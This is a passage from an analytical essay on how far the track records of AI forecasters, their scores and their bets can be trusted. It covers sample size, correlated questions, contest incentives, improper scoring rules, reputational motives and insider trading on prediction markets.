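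MacKay won a contest of this kind, in which members of the mathematics department at York gave probabilities for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 but would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to be confident that he was the best forecaster, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds. Luck can change a score by much more than 0.002. The blog post *Brier Score*, on Entropic Thoughts, warns that someone who averages 0.21 can score 0.16 in a contest of 30 questions. The forecaster who always says 70% would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

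### One cause behind many questions

These figures assume that the result of one question has nothing to do with the result of another. AI questions often turn on a single cause, the pace of progress. If models improve faster than expected, test scores, time horizons and revenue are all likely to come out high together. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, n questions carry only as much information as

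n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. Adding questions averages out the luck that is particular to each one, but it can't average out the luck they share.

| Correlation between scores | 84 questions are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Questions needed to be worth 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | No limit | 84 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 100 | 520 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20 | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | Impossible |
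| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | Impossible |

A correlation of 0.1 is small enough to overlook. If two events each have a 70% chance, learning that one has happened raises the chance of the other only to 73%. Yet with that correlation, 84 questions are worth only about nine unrelated ones, and adding more questions could never make the list worth more than ten. If the correlation is above about 0.012, even an endless list is worth fewer than 84 unrelated questions.

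*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could make its comparisons look more certain than they are. It cites the variety of its subjects and sources as some reassurance, but a list of predictions about AI alone has much less variety.

The relevant correlation is between a forecaster's scores, and it depends on what they predicted as well as on what happened. If the overall pace of progress is a surprise, someone who predicted fast progress on some measures and slow progress on others will gain on some questions and lose on others. Nearly all of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates are predictions of slow progress, so one slow decade would make most of them right at once.

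Comparing two people on the same questions removes some of the shared luck, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. *ForecastBench* gives the example of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question, in which case the better model is obvious however much the scores vary from question to question. Comparing scores this way doesn't help much when the two people disagree about the pace of AI progress, because most of the differences between their scores then depend on that pace.

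### Easy questions

A long run of correct predictions can also reflect how easy they were. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. If 17 independent predictions each had a 90% chance of coming true, at least 16 would do so about 48% of the time. The probability would be 79% if each had a 95% chance, 12% if each had an 80% chance, and about one in 7,300 if each were a coin flip. The count alone doesn't show how likely his predictions were when he made them.

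A Brier score has the same weakness. By the formula above, someone who correctly gives 90% to every event needs only about nine questions to show that they do better than someone who always says 50%. But the same is true of anyone else who could see that the events were likely.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows how much an average score rewards choosing easy questions. According to the paper, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 who wants to protect it should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. If they answer with anything between 30% and 70%, their average will get worse whatever happens.

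Comparing a forecaster with a baseline on the same questions helps account for how easy those questions were. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) takes each person's Brier score on a question, subtracts the average of all scores on that question, and divides by their standard deviation. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy question, so answering one gives little advantage. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) similarly defines skill as consistently strong performance relative to others over many questions.

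A better baseline makes the result more meaningful, but it also takes more questions to beat.

| The forecaster correctly says | The baseline says | Expected advantage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 9 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 144 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 336 |

For a list like Marcus's, someone would also have to find out what other people expected at the time. Old prediction markets recorded those expectations for GPT-5, but few of the claims on such lists ever had a market.

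### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

Skill at forecasting the near future seems to last. Scott Alexander reported on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that superforecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% kept their status. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits help predict who will do well when few results are available, but that past accuracy becomes the better predictor as results accumulate.

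It is much harder to find out whether the same people are good at forecasting distant events. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce each result. The Forecasting Research Institute began one with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

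Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Few participants changed their minds, though they could earn money by persuading others. The institute planned to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050 to see whether the people who were right early were also right later.

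The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* made the first comparison in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but experts had given much higher probabilities to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
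|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly four to one. If all four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025. If a single surprise about that pace explains them all, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result.

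Neither group did well against simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules tend to do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

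In the study, all the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy is so far little help in judging whose estimates of distant risks are most credible. According to Epoch AI, respondents to the AI Digest survey with short timelines and those with long ones were also about equally accurate in their benchmark forecasts.

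Skill and views on risk may still be related in a way that 38 questions are too few to show. Suppose, for illustration, that skill explains only a tenth of the variation in participants' scores and luck explains the rest. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would then show up as about 0.13, which is too small to tell from zero with 169 people.

Another explanation is that the two sides of the debate about AI risk expected much the same in the short run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. When two forecasters differ by only three percentage points on events that are close to coin flips, it takes about 4,400 unrelated questions to tell which is more accurate. Near-term questions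 on which the two sides agree can't show which side is right about 2100.

The estimates of distant risks may be unstable. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. If wording affects the participants even a fraction as much, it will be hard to find a stable relation between their estimates and anything else.

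Short-run success might teach forecasters the wrong habits. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that 20 years will pass without one. A forecaster who said 0% every year would then have a perfect score, slightly better than the score of one who correctly said 2%.

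The evidence from long-range forecasts is mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but also cites a later study in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on political forecasts about slow-moving variables 25 years ahead. A calibrated forecaster should expect that score if every answer is about 92% certain, so without a baseline we can't tell whether it reflects foresight or easy questions. Sempere also says that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the institute's tournament do. Both groups were chosen for their skill at short-range questions, so that skill isn't enough to settle how much change to expect.

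The next results, due in 2030, include one question on which the tournament's two groups clearly disagreed. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

### People who called the big one

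People often judge forecasters by one famous success, such as predicting a crash or a breakthrough. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts in a Wall Street Journal survey. Fang says in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions* that survey participants who correctly predicted extremely good or bad outcomes were likely to be less accurate overall.

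NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Suppose a crash happens one year in 20. Of 100 forecasters, ten predict a crash every year. The other 90 never raise a false alarm, but each has only a one-in-ten chance of predicting a real crash. When a crash comes, about 19 forecasters will have predicted it, and more than half of them will be the ten who are wrong 19 years out of 20.

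Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how strong this effect can be. They simulated one forecaster who uses the available information as well as possible and an "extremist" who adds a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. They trace the problem to selecting which forecasts to score based on what happened. Selecting them based on what the forecaster said avoids it, for example by checking every occasion on which someone predicted a crash.

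The persuasion tournament shows how much a verdict on forecasters can depend on whether someone checks their forecasts after a surprising success or after a disappointment. The experts look like better forecasters than the superforecasters on the four AI results, but they were further off on green technology, where progress was slower than expected. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also predicted far too much carbon capture from the air, and the experts predicted nearly twice as much as the superforecasters. Different experts answered the AI and green technology questions, so these results don't show that the same people were too optimistic about everything.

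### A weak record or none

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky for implying, without a track record to show it, that he forecast AI better than Metaculus users. Jotto999 asks for unambiguous predictions, registered in advance with probabilities, and enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. By the arithmetic above, hardly anyone who forecasts AI meets the last condition.

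Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but he didn't claim to have much of a record. He thought people who didn't know the field well could reasonably defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. Other commenters tried to settle the matter by asking whether Yudkowsky or Robin Hanson had been more right in an old debate about AI. Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer on how soon AI would matter, but that the growth of billion-dollar AI projects counted against Yudkowsky's picture of a small group taking over the world. Another commenter warned that people can easily look back and find reasons why their own view was "less surprised" by events.

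Even a short record can help readers choose between forecasters. Nine unrelated questions are far too few to prove that the forecaster who always says 70% is better than someone who always says 50%, but the better forecaster will have the better score after nine questions 73% of the time. A reader who knows nothing else about the two would do much better to follow the one with the better score than to toss a coin. The advantage shrinks if the questions share a cause, and it may disappear if the reader wants advice about a very different question, such as extinction.

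## How can a forecaster look good without forecasting well?

A better record is a reason to trust one forecaster over another only if it came from better forecasting. Forecasters can also improve their records through how they word their predictions, which questions they answer and what probabilities they report. Some do this on purpose, but most of these practices can also be innocent, and the record often looks the same either way.

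### Vague words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled later asking the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) and found that ordinary readers' answers for "real possibility" also ran from roughly 20% to 80%.

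A forecaster who uses a vague phrase like "serious possibility" can decide what it meant after the event. If it meant 80%, the Brier penalty is 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. If it meant 20%, the penalties are reversed. The forecaster can therefore get 0.04 every time by choosing the reading that fits the outcome.

Some claims about AI can be read in more than one way, so different outcomes can seem to confirm them. For example, a fall in 2025 would have confirmed Gary Marcus's "peak bubble" prediction for that year, but the prediction can also be made to fit a rise followed by a later fall. He may simply have been unsure about the timing. Kent's colleagues weren't trying to mislead anyone either, and believed they had agreed on something.

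A single vague statement can't show which kind of forecaster made it. Several are better evidence if someone explains them afterwards and picks the favourable reading each time, but three, as in Marcus's dispute with Oliver Habryka, are still weak evidence. Asking for a number before the event works much better.

Graders can also introduce vagueness that the forecaster avoided. AI Forecast Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a hit because an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was above 16%. If no AI had won, he could have correctly said that he never called it likely. A forecaster graded this way can gain credit when an unlikely event happens and lose nothing when it doesn't, even if they stated their probability openly, as Yudkowsky did.

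### Choosing what to predict and what to remember

A forecaster can easily build a good record by predicting near-certainties, or by giving only the earliest date a slow technology might arrive. A forecaster can also predict many unlikely things and talk only about the ones that happen. Someone who makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, should expect four hits and has a 79% chance of at least three. Three hits are enough to look far-sighted to anyone who never sees the other 17 predictions.

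The same thing happens with contests. Someone who enters ten, with a 10% chance of a prize in each, has a 65% chance of winning at least one. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, points out that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise.

A forecaster can become famous for one good call without ever boasting about it, because readers share a striking success and forget the misses. Marcus left eight predictions out of his count for 2025, but anyone could find them because he had published all 25 together. Omitted or forgotten predictions are also easy to find on platforms that store every forecast, but very hard to find when they are scattered across years of podcasts and social media posts, some of which the author may have deleted.

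Bettors can also look good by choosing overconfident opponents. Someone who accepted only bets they had a 97% chance of winning would have a 48% chance of matching Bryan Caplan's 24 wins in a row. Such bets aren't hard to find if many people hold exaggerated views. Caplan's record is good evidence that he has the useful skill of spotting overconfident people, but much weaker evidence about how he would do against a well-informed opponent.

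By contrast, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu couldn't screen out strong opponents, because they offered their bet on AI milestones to anyone. A reader can check whether a bettor faced weak opponents by comparing the odds of each bet with the odds on a market or forecasting platform at the time. Winning at even odds is little evidence of skill if the crowd already thought the result was 97% likely.

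### Contests that reward only the winner

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. Many contests award prizes by rank instead. Suppose ten people enter a contest with five unrelated questions, and all know that each event has an 80% chance. If everyone reports 80%, they tie and a random draw picks the winner, so each has a 10% chance of winning.

Now suppose one of them reports 100% on all five. They have a 33% chance that all five events happen, which would give them a perfect Brier score and make them the sole winner. If just one event doesn't happen, they score 0.20 against everyone else's 0.16 and lose. Exaggerating worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.20 but more than triples their chance of winning the prize. The severe penalty for a confident mistake doesn't deter them, because coming last is no worse than coming second.

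An entrant's best strategy depends on what the others report. If the other nine all reported 100%, someone who stuck to 80% would win whenever at least one event failed to happen, which is 67% of the time. An entrant gains by reporting something different from the others, and when the others are honest, one way to do that is to exaggerate.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed two forecasters and found that the wish to beat a rival leads them to report more extreme probabilities. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski and colleagues, 2021) notes that such misreporting also occurs in real contests. A title such as "superforecaster" can distort forecasts as much as money does. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that Tetlock helped lead, gave that title to its top 2% and paid for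 their travel to a conference.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated the effect by entering a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every answer, in a contest of five numerical questions against 30 others. With honest forecasts, this player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised that to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled players moved whichever of their forecasts was closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. These players reached the top five most often. Honest skilled players did so least often, less often even than unskilled players.

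Longer contests weaken the incentive: after roughly ten questions, the perfect forecaster had much less to gain from distorting the forecast on one of them. But in a field of 100 players and 30 questions, players whose estimates were slightly off still had about a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with 10% for the perfect forecaster. Their mistakes made their scores more variable, which raises the chance of a top finish even for players who weren't gaming the contest.

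*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a very large number of questions doesn't guarantee honesty. Even then, the best forecaster may want to report more moderate probabilities than they believe, much as a team with a lead plays safe.

A single contest can't show that a forecaster is exaggerating, because an honest forecaster who is sure of the answer would make the same forecast. Detecting exaggeration takes either many contests, to show that events the person called certain often failed to happen, or forecasts the same person made on similar questions with no prize.

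### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Some scoring rules are improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this rule is improper when questions close early if the event happens, as many do.

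In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question, so the forecast made in them counts in full. If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards should expect a penalty of

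0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.026, when the forecaster falsely reports a probability of about 74%. The honest answer of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081.

Some forecasters knowingly put points ahead of accuracy. One forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over competition law. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points soon, but a no could come only years later, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

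Sempere and Lawsen don't think most distortion is conscious. The crowd on Good Judgment Open initially gave far too high a probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, just as the flawed rule encourages. People could have drifted into this by treating misleading scores as feedback, or those who happened to start high may have risen up the rankings. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the government tournament that made superforecasters famous, but other participants voted not to fix it.

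Scores that compare people with each other cause different problems, such as rewarding those who copy the crowd. Suppose three forecasters say 40%, 60% and 80%, and a fourth, who knows nothing, copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier's penalty is 0.16 and the others' average is 0.187. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.36 and 0.387. The copier beats the others' average either way. Either Lawsen or Sempere, whichever was then in Metaculus' top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community prediction on every question. At least one of the site's top ten at the time had done worse per question than the community. Metaculus has since changed its scores, but copying can still beat the average forecaster wherever people can see the crowd's forecast before making their own.

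A forecaster who copies the crowd is easy to detect, because their forecasts stay close to the crowd's and never improve on them. Copying is often innocent, since a person who knows little about a subject should defer to the crowd. A forecaster could also cheat by creating several fake accounts that forecast badly, which would improve their own relative score.

Competition also gives forecasters a reason to keep what they know to themselves, because doing so can improve their rank without making their forecasts more accurate. The organisers of Metaculus' AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize, began requiring at least three comments from each participant after the first round. One of the site's top ten forecasters said they now commented less "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share".

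### Calibration without knowledge

An overconfident forecaster can repair their calibration record with easy questions. Suppose they gave ten events an 80% chance and only five happened. They then find 15 events that are certain to happen and give those 80% too. Now 20 of their 25 events have happened, which is 80%, and their Brier score is 0.16, as a calibrated forecaster would expect from 80% forecasts. The problem shows only when they are compared with others on the same questions, because anyone else would have given the last 15 events nearly 100%.

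Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can become as well calibrated as they like in the long run, whatever happens, using only their past forecasts, past outcomes and random choices.

The random choices matter because an opponent who controlled the weather could make a forecaster with a predictable rule look bad. The opponent would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so it would rain every time the forecaster said 40%.

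The forecaster can defend against this by using only round figures (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and keeping a record for each. If some figure has been exactly right so far, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring figures where it has rained more often than the lower one stated and less often than the higher one stated, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the days given 40% but on fewer than 50% of the days given 50%. The forecaster then chooses between those two figures with a suitably weighted coin. Rain would improve the record at 50% and worsen it at 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The opponent has to decide on the weather without knowing how the coin will land, so they can't keep making the record worse. Over time the errors shrink to about the size of the gap between the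 figures, and a finer scale makes them smaller.

Poor calibration is still a fault, even though a forecaster who passes the test this way may be unable to tell a wet day from a dry one. The method needs a long series of questions, with each answer arriving before the next forecast, which rules it out for most AI forecasts. Everyone in the AI Digest survey, for example, had to make all their forecasts before learning any of the answers. The result isn't evidence that any real forecaster has cheated this way.

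A calibration test alone can never prove that a forecaster is informed, but comparing experts can help. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities and the other doesn't, a fairly simple test comparing their forecasts can identify the informed one.

### Reputation and fundraising

Most public forecasters never enter a contest, but they still want people to think well of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*. In one version, observers judge how well informed a forecaster is by comparing the forecast with the result. Outcomes and well-informed forecasts both tend to be close to the consensus, so if observers take forecasts at face value, someone with unusual evidence gains by moving towards the consensus. Observers who understand this stop taking precise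 figures at face value, and forecasters end up conveying only a rough version of what they know. In the other version, forecasters compete for a single prize and exaggerate their differences from the consensus, for the same reason as the entrant who reported 100%.

So forecasters who want a good reputation may either herd or exaggerate, depending on whether people reward being roughly right or being the only one who was right. Both are hard to detect, because forecasters who agree may have read the same evidence, and one who disagrees may have better evidence.

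Company leaders have a further motive, because their forecasts can attract customers, staff and investors. Dario Amodei's forecast about code is a good test of how much an outsider can infer. Asked about jobs on 10 March 2025, he said that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months we "may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code". He then said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

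The forecast became stronger as others repeated it. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" correctly in its article, but expanded "the code" to "all the code produced". In a photo caption, it reported Amodei as saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year. Errors like this hurt a forecaster who turns out to be wrong, but they also give the forecaster a defence. Amodei could truthfully reply that he never said "will".

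His later accounts changed the test for whether his forecast was right. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Redwood Research noted that 70% is very different from 90%. By talking about firing, he also answered an objection about jobs rather than the more serious one about the share of code. His claim to Marc Benioff the following month, which he partly took back, also covered "a number of companies that we work with". Redwood Research thought a reasonable version of the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true.

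Amodei had an incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, and he told the same audience that the cost of training a model was heading towards $1 billion or even $10 billion. Redwood Research treats the episode as some evidence of hype, but worries more about his reluctance to admit the error than about the forecast. It also thinks the episode hurts Anthropic, because the company's plans for reducing AI risks depend partly on people trusting what it says.

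There is also evidence that he meant it. In the same talk he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields. He said that if progress stopped, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. Someone who only wanted to avoid blame would have left that out. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to start AI companies, so the leaders of these companies would tend to be optimistic even if none of them exaggerated.

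Amodei's later comments don't settle the question. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is reasonable for the several years of progress he was discussing, but it would excuse almost any miss in a forecast of three to six months.

A single forecast can't show whether the forecaster was sincere, but a pattern of errors over time could. Honest mistakes should sometimes understate a company's progress, so a long run of errors that all make the company look good would be suspicious. Readers can also compare casual remarks with documents that a company has to check. Redwood Research says it trusts specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports published with new models, much more than Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks.

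### Inside knowledge and influence

Markets on AI releases let people make money from knowing a company's plans. The Information reported that betting on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. In December 2025, a few accounts on Polymarket, where users trade with cryptocurrency, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information.

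That looks suspicious but doesn't prove anything. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI's plans would risk losing that access for a few thousand dollars, but at least one employee seems to have taken such a risk. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* said that OpenAI had dismissed someone who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades were related to GPT-5.2.

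In the largest known insider-trading case at an AI company, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with fraud and money laundering over bets that weren't about AI. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, using confidential Google data, and made about $1.2 million. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, reports that one bet was on which person Google users had searched for most in 2025, and that he allegedly backed a singer to whom most traders gave almost no chance. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

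Anyone who judged that account by its results would have seen a brilliant forecaster. Some traders apparently saw it that way, since Allyn found messages on the chat service Discord telling others to check the account before betting. People who copied its bets could also have built up an impressive record without having inside information, and perhaps without suspecting that anyone had it.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets act as a "signal". This is a reasonable defence of the price, which gets closer to the truth when an insider trades. But it doesn't make the insider's record a measure of skill, because the same person may forecast poorly on questions their employer hasn't already answered. Polymarket's trades are public, so investigators can look for large,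 well-timed bets from new accounts. However, only the company's own records can show whether the trader knew something or guessed well.

Other people can change the outcome. In several markets, people bet on which company has the best AI model, and the bets are settled using a leaderboard now called Arena. Its users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. A company can time a release to take first place on the day the bets are settled, or enter a special version of its model. In April 2025, The Verge reported that Meta had reached second place with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, that differed from the version it released. Meta did this for publicity, but the same tactic could have decided a bet.

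Voters could also manipulate the ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated from an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could change it. False news can move prices even if the outcome stays the same. Sempere and Lawsen recount how a dubious poll in 2017 cut the price of a bet on a US senator's re-election from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the site PredictIt.

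Even if nobody cheats, a ranking market can reward a trader for luck. One Polymarket contract's rules, as listed on Struct, determine the leader from a single check at noon on the final day and break ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI in a tie. According to DeFi Rate, on 31 December 2026 Kalshi, another large market, will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. Kalshi traders who back Google's Gemini 4 Carbon need that model to be first, while Polymarket traders who back Google win with any eligible Google model. If another company's model took the lead at 11 a.m., two people with the same forecast about Google could get opposite results.

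## Does being scored, or betting, make forecasters and public argument better?

Supporters of scorecards and bets hope they will improve both forecasters and public debate. People may learn something from a score even if they can game it, and a bet may make an argument more careful even if its terms are loose. Psychologists have tested both benefits in experiments, though mostly with questions about politics. The evidence is fairly strong that some methods make forecasters more accurate, but much weaker that forecasting or betting improves public argument.

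### Training and teams

The best evidence about forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the randomised experiments that the project built into its entry. Over two years, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 geopolitical outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

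In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. In each group, some people also took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to guard against overconfidence. The table shows Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, halved to fit the scale used here.

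| How they worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | None | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | Probability | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| In a team | None | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |

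Midway through a question, trained people working alone scored 10% better than untrained people working alone, and trained people in teams scored 25% better. Waiting for news helped about as much as training and a team combined. Untrained people working alone scored 0.155 in the last week, close to the midway score of trained team members. Working together may not explain all of the teams' advantage, because their members also learned how to explain and criticise forecasts.

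Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments, and that practice also helped.

In the second year, the project put 60 of its best forecasters, called superforecasters, into five elite teams. Midway through a question they scored 0.095, against 0.140 for trained people in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues compare the elite teams to a "steroid injection", but no equally good group stayed in ordinary teams, so the experiment can't separate the teams' effect from the skill their members already had. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

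Training and teams would probably help with questions about AI as well. But base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, are harder to find for a technology with few precedents. Bryan Caplan relied on a base rate for new technologies when he bet that AI wouldn't get As on his exams, and it misled him.

### Scores and feedback

Because everyone in those experiments received scores, the results don't show how starting to keep score affects forecasters. They only show what helps people who are already trying to lower their Brier score.

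Older laboratory studies tested feedback more directly. In 1992, Benson and Önkal found that telling people the results of the football games they had forecast made little difference, but showing them how well their probabilities had matched the results improved their calibration. In 2000, Stone and Opel found that feedback on people's own performance improved their calibration but not their discrimination, while lessons about the subject improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

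A scorecard may therefore help people who forecast AI learn to say 70% instead of 90%, without helping them predict which benchmark will jump next. Even the first benefit depends on the scorecard including probabilities, and most published lists of AI predictions don't include them.

People whose work gives them constant feedback tend to be well calibrated. Mellers and colleagues cite studies of expert bridge players, racetrack bettors and meteorologists predicting rain, all of whom repeatedly got clear results. The weather forecasters in Glenn Brier's 1950 paper were much less well calibrated. Feedback is a likely reason for the improvement, but better weather models could also have contributed.

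### Answering to an audience

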